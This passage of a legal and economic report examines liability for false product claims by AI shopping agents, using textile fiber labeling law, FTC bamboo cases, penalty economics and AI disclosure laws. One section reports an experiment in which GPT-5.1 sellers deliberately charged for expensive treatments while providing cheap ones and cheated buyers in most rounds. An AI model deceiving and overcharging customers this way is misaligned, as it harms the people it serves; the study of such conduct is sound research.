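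Sellers can't make up their own fiber names. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules and Regulations Under the Textile Fiber Products Identification Act* (2015) define polyester as a manufactured fiber whose main substance is at least 85% by weight a certain kind of ester, and rayon as regenerated cellulose, regardless of which plant the cellulose came from.

The EU's Regulation 1007/2011 also lists permitted fiber names and requires percentages in descending order. It applies to products with at least 80% textile fiber, as the law firm BCLP notes. The regulation sets out laboratory methods for measuring the percentages. For a blend of cotton and polyester, the laboratory dries and weighs a sample, then soaks it in 75% sulfuric acid, which dissolves the cotton. It then rinses, dries and weighs the polyester that remains.

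The dry weights need a correction because cotton normally holds more moisture than polyester. The regulation adds 8.5% to the cotton's weight and 1.5% to the polyester's. One gram of the shirt shop's fabric would leave about 0.616 grams of polyester, so 0.384 grams of cotton had dissolved. With the moisture added, there are 0.625 grams of polyester and 0.417 grams of cotton, or 60% polyester and 40% cotton.

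American and European rules both allow the actual fiber content of a blend to differ from its label by up to three percentage points. A shirt labeled 40% cotton can contain between 37% and 43%. The FTC's *Threading Your Way*, a guide for businesses, explains that this covers unintended variation in manufacturing. A company that knows its shirt is 37% cotton has to label it 37%. If the difference is larger than three points, the company has to prove that the difference was unavoidable and that the company took due care.

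When a seller claims that a product contains only one fiber, American law allows no difference between the claimed and actual fiber content, although it disregards some trim and decoration. In the FTC's example, a seller can't call a blouse of 97% silk and 3% polyester "100% silk" because the polyester was added on purpose. The EU allows up to 2% of stray fibers in a "100%" product, or 5% if the fibers were carded, but only if good manufacturing couldn't have avoided them.

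### The shirt's missing 60%

The shirt shop's agent said "100% organic cotton", but the shirt is 40% cotton. The three-point tolerance doesn't apply to a claim about a single fiber, and even if it did, the shirt would need to be at least 97% cotton. In the EU, the shirt has 30 times the permitted amount of stray fiber, and the manufacturer added the polyester deliberately.

The Textile Act declares false fiber advertising an unfair and deceptive practice, so the FTC doesn't need a survey and doesn't have to show that a "significant minority" of consumers were misled or that the fabric mattered to the purchase. By contrast, the British advertising regulator asked how customers understood Nike's "Sustainable Materials" claim.

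The agent's "100% cotton" claim is false whether or not the cotton is organic. Other fiber claims need some interpretation, because the American rules also cover words that only imply a fiber. People could disagree about whether "denim" implies cotton or "silky" implies silk.

If the agent misquotes the catalog and says the shirt is "42% cotton," the shop probably couldn't rely on the tolerance. The tolerance allows for manufacturing variation between the fabric and the percentages on the label, not for an agent's misquotation. Still, the FTC seems very unlikely to sue over a two-point error.

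### Online listings and chat answers

The two systems differ in what they require of a web page. The table applies them to the shirt.

| Online listing | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention fiber | Allowed | Not allowed, because customers must see the composition before they buy |
| Mentions cotton | Must list "polyester, cotton", but can leave out the percentages | Must give "60% polyester, 40% cotton" |
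| Country of origin | Must say "made in U.S.A.", "imported" or both | Not covered by the fiber regulation |

An American listing that says only "soft cotton-blend shirt" breaks the rules, even though the shirt is a cotton blend. The fiber names must appear together, in letters of the same size, and an asterisk with a footnote isn't enough.

No American court or regulator seems to have decided whether these rules cover a chatbot's answer. Under the act's broadest provision, a product is misbranded if a seller has falsely "advertised, or otherwise identified" its fibers. Those words don't require a public audience or writing, so they easily cover a chatbot's answer about fabric and would cover a voice assistant's too. The shirt's correct collar label is no defense, because the false answer alone makes the shirt misbranded.

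The duty to list every fiber is narrower because it applies only to a "written advertisement" that helps sell the product. This includes advertisements on "the Internet and similar electronic media". A chat reply is written and helps sell the shirt, but the shop could argue that an advertisement addresses the public and that a chat is more like a conversation with a sales assistant. This matters if the agent gives a true but incomplete answer, such as "Yes, it has cotton in it." The shop can avoid the argument by having the agent give the whole fiber line every time.

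The EU fiber regulation's duty to state a textile's composition covers labels, packaging, catalogs and trade literature. A chat answer isn't a label and probably isn't trade literature. A false answer is still unlawful under the directive on unfair commercial practices, which also covers composition, and the fiber regulation determines what the correct answer is.

The American act also exempts a publisher, or another "advertising agency or medium", that gives the FTC on request the name and address of whoever caused the advertisement to appear. The seller of the product can't use this exemption, so it wouldn't help the shirt shop. The operator of an independent assistant could use it for a false listing that a seller had supplied. If the cotton claim came from the assistant, though, the operator could name only itself.

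### The delayed EU revision

The current EU regulation covers only fiber composition, and the European Commission wants to update it, partly because member states have added their own differing labeling rules. The European Parliament's *Revision of the textile labelling regulation* gave the second quarter of 2026 as the target for a proposal. The Commission's internal review board had earlier delayed the proposal over concerns about the draft impact assessment, especially the effects on recycling, according to the European Outdoor Group's *Textile Labelling Regulation (TLR) proposal delayed to Q1 2026*.

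On June 12, trade associations urged the Commission to go ahead with the revision (EuroCommerce, *Joint call for a timely and targeted revision*, 2026). According to texfash's *Fibre Composition Labelling and the Digital Product Passport Need Clearer Boundaries*, they also want tolerances that suit recycled fibers, whose composition is harder to control. In July, the environmental group ECOS was still calling for "a bold proposal" in *High time to revise the EU Textile Labelling Regulation* (2026). The revision would be a good opportunity to settle whether shopping agents' answers count as trade literature.

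### Rayon sold as bamboo

The FTC's best-known fiber cases involve shops that sold rayon as "bamboo". When a factory dissolves bamboo with chemicals and turns its cellulose into fiber, the result is rayon, as it would be with cellulose from another plant. A seller can call the fiber "rayon made from bamboo" if that is true, but not simply "bamboo", even if customers would consider that a fair description.

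In August 2009 the FTC announced three settlements and one administrative case against companies that had done this, and published an alert for businesses. In January 2010 it sent warning letters to 78 retailers, explaining why the practice was illegal and enclosing a summary of earlier decisions. It also warned them, as it later recalled, that failing to correct labels or advertising "could subject the company to civil penalties".

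Some of the retailers carried on. Amazon, Leon Max, Macy's and Sears agreed in 2013 to pay a total of $1.26 million, and Bed Bath & Beyond, Nordstrom, J.C. Penney and Backcountry.com agreed in 2015 to pay $1.3 million.

The largest penalties came in April 2022, when Kohl's agreed to pay $2.5 million and Walmart $3 million. According to the FTC, each had marketed at least two dozen rayon products as bamboo in titles and descriptions since January 2015. The complaints also challenged environmental claims, because making rayon requires toxic chemicals and releases hazardous pollutants. Kohl's had used phrases such as "made with sustainable bamboo", according to Willkie's *Major department store chains pay millions of dollars to settle greenwashing claims* (2022). Because both companies settled, no court ruled on disputed facts. The orders bar them from calling textiles bamboo without proof and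 require them to keep records and report on their compliance.

Both companies had received the 2010 letters, according to the Department of Justice's *Kohl’s and Walmart Agree to Pay $5.5 Million in Combined Penalties*. The letters mattered because the FTC can seek these penalties only if the company knew that the conduct was illegal. According to the FTC's textile guide, the knowledge required is knowledge of the law. On that reading, a retailer that had received such a letter couldn't escape a penalty by saying it didn't know what its AI agent was telling customers.

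An agent could easily repeat the bamboo mistake. If a product page says "viscose made from bamboo" (viscose is a common type of rayon) and the agent shortens this to "bamboo", it turns a lawful description into an unlawful one. Many websites advertise "bamboo" sheets and socks, so a language model's training data probably contains the wrong name many times.

### The supplier's guaranty

A shop can't test every shirt it buys, so the Textile Act lets it rely on a supplier's written promise, called a guaranty. Under the U.S. Code's *Exclusion of misbranded textile fiber products*, which also contains the guaranty section, the system works like this:

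1. The manufacturer or wholesaler promises in writing that the product isn't misbranded or falsely invoiced. It has to reside in the United States, sign the promise, and give its name and address.
2. The promise can cover the goods in one sale or everything the supplier sells to that shop. The supplier can also file a general guaranty with the FTC.
3. The shop receives the guaranty in good faith and sells the shirts.
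4. If the label turns out to be wrong, the shop can show the guaranty as a defense to a charge under the act.
5. The FTC can then pursue the supplier for giving a false guaranty, unless the supplier had itself relied on one from further up the chain.

An invoice that only lists "60% polyester, 40% cotton" isn't a guaranty. A foreign manufacturer can't give a valid guaranty, which is a serious limitation because so much clothing is imported. Since 2013 the FTC has had a policy of not suing retailers that can't legally get a guaranty, provided they don't "embellish or misrepresent" the manufacturer's claims, don't sell the goods under their own private label, and had no reason to know of the violation.

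The guaranty protects the shop well if the agent only repeats the supplier's mistake. Suppose an American manufacturer guarantees a shirt that it has wrongly labeled 100% cotton, and the shop's agent repeats the claim to a thousand customers. The shop has a good defense under the Textile Act because the false claim came from the manufacturer that gave the guaranty.

In the report's main example, the manufacturer correctly declared 60% polyester and the shop's own agent changed that figure. The shop could still try to rely on the wording of the act, under which no one with a valid guaranty "shall be guilty of an unlawful act" under the section that bans false advertising. The FTC's standard form for a continuing guaranty includes a promise that the products "will not be" falsely advertised. The shop could add that it received the guaranty in good faith, long before the agent said anything.

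This argument would probably fail, although no court seems to have ruled on it. The manufacturer's promise makes sense as a promise about the goods and claims it supplied. If it also covered whatever a shop's agent might say later, a false statement in a chat the manufacturer knew nothing about would make its guaranty false. Under the FTC's fur rules, a shop hasn't received a guaranty in good faith if it knows that the fur is falsely advertised or hasn't examined the advertisement. The textile rules have no such section, but the fur rule suggests that the FTC never meant guaranties to protect a shop's own false advertising.

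Under the 2013 policy, which is clearer, an agent that describes a polyester blend as "100% organic cotton" has misrepresented the manufacturer's claim. The shop then loses the policy's protection, even if nobody there intended the error. Similarly, EU law normally makes the manufacturer or importer responsible for the label's accuracy, but a shop takes on the manufacturer's duties if it sells the product under its own name or modifies the label's content.

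Even a valid guaranty is a defense only under the Textile Act. It doesn't prevent the customer from returning the shirt or suing for breach of warranty.

### How often fiber labels are wrong

Inspectors in an EU campaign tested 132 garments and found that 49 (37%) had labels that misstated the materials. The garments were made from wool, cotton and blends, and included 44 tops and 36 items of baby clothing, according to the European Commission's *Inaccurate clothing labels a systemic issue, EU testing finds*. Some labels named the right fibers but gave the wrong percentages. Others hid cheaper fibers, according to EU Reporter's *Inaccurate clothing labels a systemic issue, EU testing finds*.

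*Inaccurate clothing labels 'systemic' in EU, tests find* (Lawler, 2026) reported the results on July 2. The tests covered only 132 garments, so even if the sample were random, the true rate of inaccurate labels could be anywhere from about 29% to 46%. Inspectors also often choose products they already suspect, which would make the measured rate too high for clothing in general.

Researchers in a much larger Dutch study scanned more than 10,000 garments with Fibersort, a machine that identifies fibers from the near-infrared light they reflect. The Dutch infrastructure ministry commissioned the study from Circle Economy, an organization that promotes reuse and recycling, after textile sorters noticed labels that didn't match the fabric. In 41% of cases the label didn't match, according to Circle Economy's *Labels Accuracy Report launches during Fashion Revolution Week 2020* (2020). Only 34%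 of the garments had labels that gave the right cotton content. The two figures must use different measures, because a label that matched the fabric should also have given the right cotton content.

FashionUnited's *#Whatsinmyclothes* reports that an outside laboratory had tested the machine in 2019 and found it very accurate. The worst mismatches were in blends, especially of cotton and polyester, which is a concern for the shirt shop. But the garments were mostly cheap and had already been discarded, according to the abstract reproduced in Value Match's *Circle Economy Clothing Labels Accurate or Not*. New clothes from a careful manufacturer could well have more accurate labels.

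Even so, wrong labels could cause more false answers than the agent making things up. Suppose 10,000 of the shirt shop's 100,000 monthly questions are about fiber, and 37% of its labels are wrong. An agent that quoted every label correctly would still give about 3,700 inaccurate answers, compared with the 2,000 false answers of all kinds in the original example. Many would be wrong by only a few percentage points, and few customers would care whether a shirt is 40% or 45% cotton, but a cheap fiber sold as wool is more serious.

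To find these errors, the shop would have to test the fabric, as the FTC advises importers to do periodically. Comparing the agent's answers with the catalog wouldn't reveal them, because the two match.

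## How far liability makes deployers careful

A shop that is liable for its agent's false claims still has to decide how much to spend on preventing them. If few misled customers ask for their money back, compensating those few may be cheaper than fixing the agent.

### The cost of care

Economists usually assume that a firm takes a precaution when the precaution costs less than the expected liability it avoids. Expected liability is the amount the firm would have to pay multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

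Suppose each of the shirt shop's 2,000 false answers a month costs a customer $10, or $20,000 in total. A pre-publication check would cost the shop $5,000 a month and stop 90% of the errors. It would prevent $18,000 of harm, so it is clearly worth having. (All these figures are invented.)

Under strict liability, the shop pays for the harm however careful it has been. If every misled customer recovered the $10, the shop would pay $20,000 a month without the check. With the check, it would pay $7,000 ($5,000 for the check and $2,000 for the errors that got past it), so it would choose the check.

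Under negligence, the shop pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If courts considered the check reasonable care, a shop that used it would pay only the $5,000. That shop would also choose the check, but its customers would bear the remaining $2,000 of harm.

The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that the two rules also lead to different amounts of a risky activity. Suppose the agent is worth $6,500 a month to the shop before the cost of the check. Under negligence, the shop gains $1,500 a month and keeps the agent, even though the remaining errors cost customers $2,000. Under strict liability, the shop would lose $500 a month, so it would switch the agent off.

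Courts also need less information under strict liability. A judge needs to know only the harm, because the shop can weigh the cost of each possible check against the errors it stops.

### When only 1% of customers recover their loss

Both rules work much less well if most customers never claim. The table shows the shop's monthly costs under strict liability.

| | Without the check | With the check |
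|---|---|---|
| Harm to customers | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Shop's cost if every customer recovers | $20,000 | $7,000 |
| Shop's cost if 1% recover | $200 | $5,020 |

If 1% of customers recover their loss, a check that prevents $18,000 of harm saves the shop only $180 in compensation. Buying the check would leave the shop $4,820 a month worse off.

The check would pay for itself only if at least about 28% of misled customers recovered their loss. Under a negligence rule, 25% would be enough, because a shop that used the check would owe customers nothing. But customers would also have to prove that the shop was careless, so fewer would probably win.

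The share of customers who get their money back depends heavily on the type of claim. A customer who finds polyester on the label may return the shirt. If each return cost the shop about $10 and 30% of misled customers sent their shirts back, the shop would pay for the check even without the threat of a lawsuit. Hardly anyone returns a shirt because the cotton wasn't organic, since customers can't tell. Liability to individual customers therefore gives the shop very little reason to prevent errors unless customers are likely to notice them.

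### Raising the penalty to match the odds

In a 1968 article on crime, the economist Gary Becker analyzed how the chance and severity of punishment combine to deter people. If the chance falls, the penalty has to rise to keep the expected punishment the same. In 1998, A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell applied this idea to damages. They proposed that courts set damages at the harm divided by the probability that the wrongdoer has to pay for it.

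For the shirt shop, that means $10 divided by 1%, or $1,000 for each successful claim. Without the check, 20 customers a month would win, so the shop would again owe $20,000. With the check, two would win, and it would owe $2,000.

A smaller multiplier would be enough for this check. It prevents 18 successful claims a month, so it pays for itself once each claim costs the shop about $278, or 28 times the loss. If the check cost $10,000, it would still be worth buying for the customers' sake, but the shop would buy it with a multiplier of 100 and not with one of 28.

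The risk of a regulator's fine could instead make the check worth paying for. Over a year, the check costs the shop $57,840 more than it saves in compensation. If a shop without the check had a 1% chance each year of a fine, the fine would have to be about $5.8 million to offset that difference. If the chance were 10%, a fine of about $580,000 would be enough.

A shop can't pay more than it has, which limits how far a larger fine can make up for a low chance of being caught. If the shirt shop's assets were worth $1 million, a 1% chance each year of losing them all would be an expected cost of only $10,000 a year. To raise that cost further, the regulator would have to catch such shops more often.

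The fine must also depend on what the shop did. If the regulator would impose the same fine for 200 false answers a month as for 2,000, the check would help the shop only by making an investigation less likely.

Multipliers can also make a shop too careful. If the court assumed that 1% of customers recovered their loss but 10% did, the shop would pay ten times the harm its agent caused. The shop might then tell the agent to refuse questions it would nearly always answer correctly.

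### What an American shop risks

The FTC used to obtain refunds for consumers by suing directly in federal court under section 13(b) of the FTC Act. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), which involved a payday lender ordered to pay $1.27 billion, the Supreme Court unanimously held that this section allows injunctions but not refunds.

The FTC can still seek refunds by a slower route. It first has to win an administrative order against the company, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That would be hard to show for a false product attribute that an agent generated by accident, at least until customers had complained about it.

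Fines are also hard to get in a first case. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that the FTC normally can't obtain civil penalties just because a company ran a deceptive ad. An article on Mondaq lists three situations in which it can:

- The company violates a final FTC order that already applies to it.
- The company breaks an FTC rule knowingly, or when the violation should have been obvious.
- The company commits a "penalty offense", a practice that the FTC has already found unlawful in a case against someone else, and knows that the practice is unlawful.

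The maximum FTC civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*. MLex's *US FTC publishes inflation-adjusted civil penalty amounts for 2025* (2025) confirms that it covers all three situations. The maximum normally rises with inflation every January, but there was no cost-of-living adjustment for 2026, according to another agency's notice in the Federal Register (2026).

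To use the penalty-offense route, the FTC first sends a company a notice, like its 2010 letters about bamboo. In April 2023 it sent about 670 companies notices listing practices that included making objective claims about a product without a reasonable basis. If the shirt shop had received that notice, the FTC could seek penalties the first time it sued the shop over "organic cotton", but a small shop is unlikely to have been on the list.

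A few FTC rules could also expose a shop to penalties without a notice. National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) mentions the rules on "Made in USA" labels and on reviews and testimonials. The "Made in USA" rule mainly covers labels and similar marks, so it may not apply to a sentence in a chat.

The main weakness of the federal penalty is that most shops have never received a notice or an order, so the expected penalty for their first false claim is close to zero. In Britain, the CMA can fine a first offender. Where a federal penalty is available, it is large enough. The $53,088 maximum is about 5,300 times the $10 loss in the example. If the FTC could impose it for just one in every 5,300 false answers, the expected penalty would match the harm. In practice, courts go well below the maximum because they have to consider how blameworthy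 the company was and what it can afford.

State authorities fill part of this gap. California's attorney general, for example, can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of the state's false advertising law without first warning the company. That is more than the $1,000 penalty that would deter the shirt shop if the state penalized 1% of its false answers.

### Class actions

A class action could increase the share of customers who recover their loss, because one lawsuit covers everyone who was misled. *False Advertising* (Rhodes and Wilson, 2017) mentions that Skechers paid $40 million over false claims that its toning shoes helped with weight loss, and that Kellogg's paid $5 million over false claims that its cereals strengthened children's immune systems. Both companies published their claims, which reached many buyers in the same form.

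False chat answers are harder to combine into one case because the questions and answers vary. But the shop's log may show exactly who was told that the shirt was organic, which is more than most advertisers know about who saw an ad.

The money may also be too small to interest a lawyer. The shirt shop's false answers cause $240,000 of harm a year, and a lawyer taking a third of a full recovery would earn $80,000 for what could be years of work. Many online shops' terms also require customers to arbitrate disputes individually, and the Supreme Court upheld such a term in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011).

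New York sets a minimum award of $50, five times the loss, but its own courts generally don't allow class actions for minimum awards. Federal courts do, but they normally accept a class action under state law only if more than $5 million is at stake. Even if all the shirt shop's misled customers lived in New York, their minimum awards for three years of false answers would total only $3.6 million. A retailer ten times as large could pass the $5 million threshold and face a class action.

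### Why the harshest penalty may not be best

The calculation so far treats every false claim as a pure loss, which suggests that raising the penalty helps until shops become overcautious. Some economists have found other reasons to limit penalties.

Corts (2014), in *Finite Optimal Penalties for False Advertising*, considers firms that know how likely their product is to be good but would have to pay for a test to be certain. A firm whose product is probably good may make a "speculative claim" that it is good, which gives buyers some information even though it is sometimes false. An enormous penalty would force such firms to pay for the test or say nothing, and the test may cost more than it is worth. The regulator therefore does best to set a limited penalty and accept some false claims.

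This argument fits some of the agent's answers better than others. If the agent is right 98% of the time, customers gain a lot from its answers, and a penalty that stopped it from answering would deprive them of 98 true answers for every two false ones. But when the agent invents a product attribute, its answer reflects none of the shop's private knowledge, so customers learn nothing from it.

Rhodes and Wilson reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. In their model, a single seller knows whether its product is good or bad. A regulator sets the expected penalty for falsely claiming that the product is good. The seller then chooses a claim and a price, and buyers decide whether to buy. Buyers can't check the claim, but they understand the seller's incentives and know how often such claims are false.

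When false claims become more common, some buyers pay too much for a bad product, which the paper calls the persuasion effect. But buyers also trust all claims less, so the seller has to charge less even when the product is good, which is the price effect. Buyers gain overall if the price effect is larger.

The paper includes a numerical example in which half the products are good. If one unit of value is $10, a good product is worth between $15 and $25 to different buyers, and a bad one between $0 and $10. The model then gives these results:

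| Expected penalty per potential buyer | How often a seller with a bad product lies | Price when the seller claims the product is good | Average gain per potential buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12.50 or more | Never | $15.00 | $3.13 |
| $7.50 | Half the time | $10.00 | $4.06 |
| About $5 or less | Always | $8.75 | $3.83 |

With the harshest penalty, buyers can believe every claim, but the seller uses that trust to charge $15. With the middle penalty, only two-thirds of products advertised as good are good, so the seller can charge only $10. Buyers are 30% better off on average with the middle penalty, even though some get a bad product.

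If bad products are dangerous or most products are bad, the persuasion effect is usually larger, and buyers do best under a penalty that stops all false claims. Rhodes and Wilson also find that harsher penalties look somewhat better when sellers can invest in quality, because false claims reduce the reward for making a good product.

The case for applying this leniency to the shirt shop is weak. The price effect occurs only if customers know how often the agent is wrong and the shop lowers its prices because of their doubts. Customers don't know the agent's error rate, and the shop sets the shirt's price before the agent says anything. Rival shops also already limit what it can charge.

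Besides penalizing false claims, regulators can require sellers to have evidence before making a claim. In an earlier model, Corts (2009), in *Inducing Information Provision through Competition Policy*, found that adding this requirement to a ban on false claims often leaves buyers better informed. A regulator could also detect a missing organic certificate more easily than a false claim about how the cotton was grown.

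### Share prices after FTC cases

Companies may lose more from an FTC case than the law makes them pay. The economist Sam Peltzman studied 23 advertising cases from 1960 to 1975, when the FTC could order a company to stop an ad but didn't fine it for a first violation. *Why Wonder Bread Lost No Dough* (Higgins and McChesney, 2003) reports that he found companies lost 1% to 2% of their stock market value in the month before the FTC filed its complaint and about 2% more in the month after.

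The effects on advertising and sales were less dramatic. A 1982 summary of Peltzman's working paper, in the Cato Institute's *New Light on New-Issue Regulation*, says that companies cut their total advertising of the affected brand, not only the ad in question. Sales figures were mixed, and Pepsodent toothpaste lost market share even though it won its case. Peltzman also warned that his data didn't clearly show whether the ads had been false, so a fall in share price doesn't prove that the FTC was protecting anyone.

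A larger study by Alan Mathios and Mark Plummer, which Higgins and McChesney also describe, covered 136 cases from 1963 to 1985. It generally found bigger losses than Peltzman had, even for companies that eventually won. But companies lost nothing when the FTC announced the case and the settlement together.

Higgins and McChesney examined one such settlement, over a television ad suggesting that the calcium in Wonder Bread helped children think. The maker had dropped the ad after eight to ten weeks because it didn't work, well over a year before the FTC announced the case in March 2002. The maker's share price didn't change significantly over the two days after the announcement. Higgins and McChesney argue that the claim hadn't influenced buyers. They had worked as consultants for the company in the case, although it didn't pay them to write the article.

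A case about a chatbot could easily resemble the Wonder Bread case. The shop would probably correct the agent as soon as the FTC contacted it, and "organic cotton" was never part of its marketing plan, so investors might hardly react. These studies also cover only publicly traded companies that the FTC had decided to pursue, so they provide little evidence about a small shop that has almost no chance of facing an FTC case.

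Some evidence suggests that the duty to substantiate claims improved advertising more widely. Sauer and Leffler (1990), in *Did the Federal Trade Commission's Advertising Substantiation Program Promote More Credible Advertising?*, looked at what changed after the FTC introduced the requirement in the early 1970s. They couldn't observe consumers' trust in ads directly, so they examined how heavily companies advertised, which media they chose, how media companies' wealth changed and how well new brands did. If people trust ads more, for example, an unknown brand should find it easier to win customers by advertising. They concluded that ads had become more credible. However, the requirement applied to the whole country at once, so its effects are difficult to separate from other changes in the 1970s.

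### Ski resorts and fresh snow

The clearest field evidence that sellers respond to incentives comes from ski resorts, which measure and report their own snowfall. In *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?*, Zinman and Zitzewitz (2016) collected 56,402 snow reports from 437 American and Canadian resorts for the 2004–05 to 2007–08 seasons. They compared the reports with data from nearby weather stations and from a government model that estimates snowfall at precise locations.

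In the reports that could be matched to both government sources, resorts reported an average of 1.40 inches of new snow a day, while the model estimated 1.22 inches and the weather stations recorded 1.08. The paper describes this as 12% to 23% more snow, but those percentages fit the averages only if the differences are divided by the resorts' own figure. Relative to the government figures, the resorts reported about 15% and 30% more.

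Some of that difference could be real, because resorts are built in snowy spots. The researchers therefore compared weekends with weekdays. More people can choose where to ski at weekends, so an exaggerated report brings in more customers then, but snowfall doesn't depend on the day of the week. Resorts reported 0.24 inches, or about 22%, more snow on weekend days, while the government model showed no significant weekend difference. Many resorts reported accurately, but perhaps 10% to 15% added half an inch or more at weekends.

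About 59% of the resorts offered a money-back guarantee, usually a full refund for skiers who left after no more than one run. Resorts without a guarantee exaggerated snowfall more at weekends, by roughly 0.15 inches. A guarantee works much like liability with a high recovery rate, because a disappointed skier gets the money back at the ticket office without proving anything. But the statistical evidence is only moderately strong, and honest resorts may simply be more willing to offer guarantees.

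In January 2009, a popular iPhone app began letting skiers post their own snow reports from the slopes. The exaggeration then disappeared. The researchers call this result "merely suggestive" because other things, such as webcams, were changing at the same time.

The shirt shop could copy the guarantee by paying $20 to any customer whose shirt didn't match what the agent had said. That would work well for false claims about polyester, which customers can check on the label, but it would do little for false claims about organic cotton, which they can't easily check.

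### AI sellers under a liability rule

In these studies, people ran the resorts and wrote the ads. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) tested how AI sellers behave when buyers can't judge what they need. They simulated markets in which four sellers competed for four buyers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played every seller and buyer.

Each buyer had either a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the sellers knew which. Sellers could provide a cheap treatment, which cost them 2 points and solved only small problems, or an expensive one, which cost them 6 points and solved either kind. A buyer whose problem was solved received 10 points minus the price, and a buyer who stayed out of the market received 1.6 points.

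The researchers ran 50 single-round markets for each combination of rules and instructions. Without any rules, sellers with no particular goal always planned to provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one, and no buyer took part. Under the liability rule, every buyer took part and sellers solved every problem. Sellers still charged an average of 8 points for either treatment, so a buyer gained only 2 points, slightly more than by staying out. In standard theory, competition would push the price down to 5 points.

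This is weaker support for liability than it looks, because the liability rule made it impossible for a seller to leave a problem unsolved. If the problem was big, the seller had to choose the expensive treatment, and there were no lawsuits, fines or inspections. The experiment therefore shows what happens when sellers always comply. It doesn't test the shirt shop's situation, in which the shop can break the rule and 99% of misled customers never recover anything. Erlei and Meub note that liability is often difficult or impossible to enforce in real markets.

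The longer games, which lasted 16 rounds, had no liability rule. AI sellers with no particular goal gave inadequate treatment for 99.8% of big problems when buyers couldn't recognize sellers from earlier rounds, and for 87% when they could. In an earlier experiment with human players and nearly the same rules, the rates were 73% and 64%. The AI buyers kept coming back as long as prices were low, so the sellers lost little by cheating.

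Changing the sellers' instructions had a much larger effect. When the researchers told the sellers to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, the 99.8% fell to 1.7%. A deployer writes its agent's instructions, so it could make a similar change at almost no cost. But the sellers were cheating on purpose, and an instruction to be fair wouldn't correct a wrong catalog entry. The results also come from one model playing an artificial game. A closer test of liability would let the sellers cheat and fine them only some of the time.

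## What disclosure rules and warnings achieve

If liability gives a shop little reason to prevent false claims, the law can at least make the shop warn its customers. "Disclosure" can mean any of three messages:

- an AI notice, such as "You are chatting with an AI assistant"
- a general warning, such as "AI can make mistakes"
- a specific notice, such as "Our records don't show whether this cotton is organic".

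Only the specific notice contains any information about the shirt. Most disclosure laws so far require the AI notice.

### What the laws require

| Law | In force since | When a business must disclose | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | August 2, 2026 | By the start of the conversation, unless the AI is obvious | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Utah | May 7, 2025 | When a customer clearly asks | $2,500 per violation |
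| Maine | September 2025 | When a reasonable consumer could take the chatbot for a human | $1,000 |
| California | July 1, 2019 | When a bot would otherwise deceive people in order to sell something | None in the bot law itself |
| New York | June 9, 2026 | When an ad contains a computer-generated human performer | $1,000, then $5,000 for each later violation |

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, but the chatbot rule took effect on schedule. That rule applies to the "provider", meaning the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider is usually the supplier if the shirt shop rents a ready-made agent, but it is the shop if the shop had the agent built and runs it under the shop's name.

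The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what counts as a proper notice. One prominent notice before the conversation usually suffices, though the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings such as complaints handling. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, nor is calling the program an "assistant". The Commission very narrowly interprets the exception for cases where the use of AI is obvious, and the law firm Gleiss Lutz concludes that chatbots recommending products in online shops generally don't qualify.

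The rule doesn't cover AI drafts that an employee properly reviews and sends, or the shop's AI-written listings. Under a separate rule, the provider of a text generator has to mark its output in a form that software can detect, and the grace period for older systems ended on December 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a visible label is necessary only for unreviewed text that informs the public on matters of public interest. An ordinary shirt listing wouldn't need one.

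Utah requires less of a shop, which has to disclose that its agent is AI only if a customer asks. Under the Utah Code, a business is safe from enforcement of this rule if its agent identifies itself as AI at the start and throughout the conversation. That protection doesn't cover false product claims. Members of licensed professions have to disclose the AI without being asked in high-risk interactions, such as medical advice.

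Maine's rule covers any program that simulates human conversation (Maine Legislature, *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot*, 2025), so it would include a scripted chatbot that the EU rule might not cover. Maine's attorney general enforces the state's rule, according to CompliancePoint's *Maine’s New AI Transparency Law*.

New York's law is about the people who appear in advertisements. Suppose the shirt shop runs an ad in which a computer-generated model wears the shirt above the words "100% organic cotton". The shop must disclose that the model is synthetic if it knows this, but the law has no effect on the words. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) points out that the duty to disclose doesn't depend on whether the ad is misleading. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025)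 exempts audio ads.

California's bot law is the only one of the five that mentions the content of a message. As enacted in 2018, it bans using a bot online with intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive them about the message's content and so make a sale. A false "organic cotton" claim made by accident doesn't meet that description, and a business that discloses the bot isn't liable under this law.

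None of the five rules requires a correct answer, or even a warning that an answer may be wrong. The EU rule comes closest in purpose, since the Commission says it is meant partly to help people avoid relying too much on AI. But a shop that labeled its agent properly would comply with all five even if the agent described polyester as organic cotton, and only the older laws on misleading claims would apply to that description.

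### What happened when a sales bot identified itself

Businesses have had a strong reason to hide their use of bots. Xueming Luo and three colleagues measured it in *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), an experiment in which more than 6,200 customers received tightly scripted sales calls. The customers came from a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. The researchers randomly assigned each customer to a human or a chatbot. Some chatbots disclosed at the start of the call that they were bots, some did so later, and some never did.

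Chatbots that never disclosed that they were chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When chatbots disclosed this at the start, purchases fell by more than 79.7%, which would put their sales slightly below those of inexperienced workers. Customers were curt with these chatbots and thought them less knowledgeable and less empathetic, even though they followed the same script.

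So people don't always ignore an AI notice. But these customers were reacting to the bot itself, not to any mistake it had made, so an accurate bot would have lost just as many sales as an inaccurate one. A notice with that effect gives shops a reason to avoid bots or hide them, but not to make them accurate.

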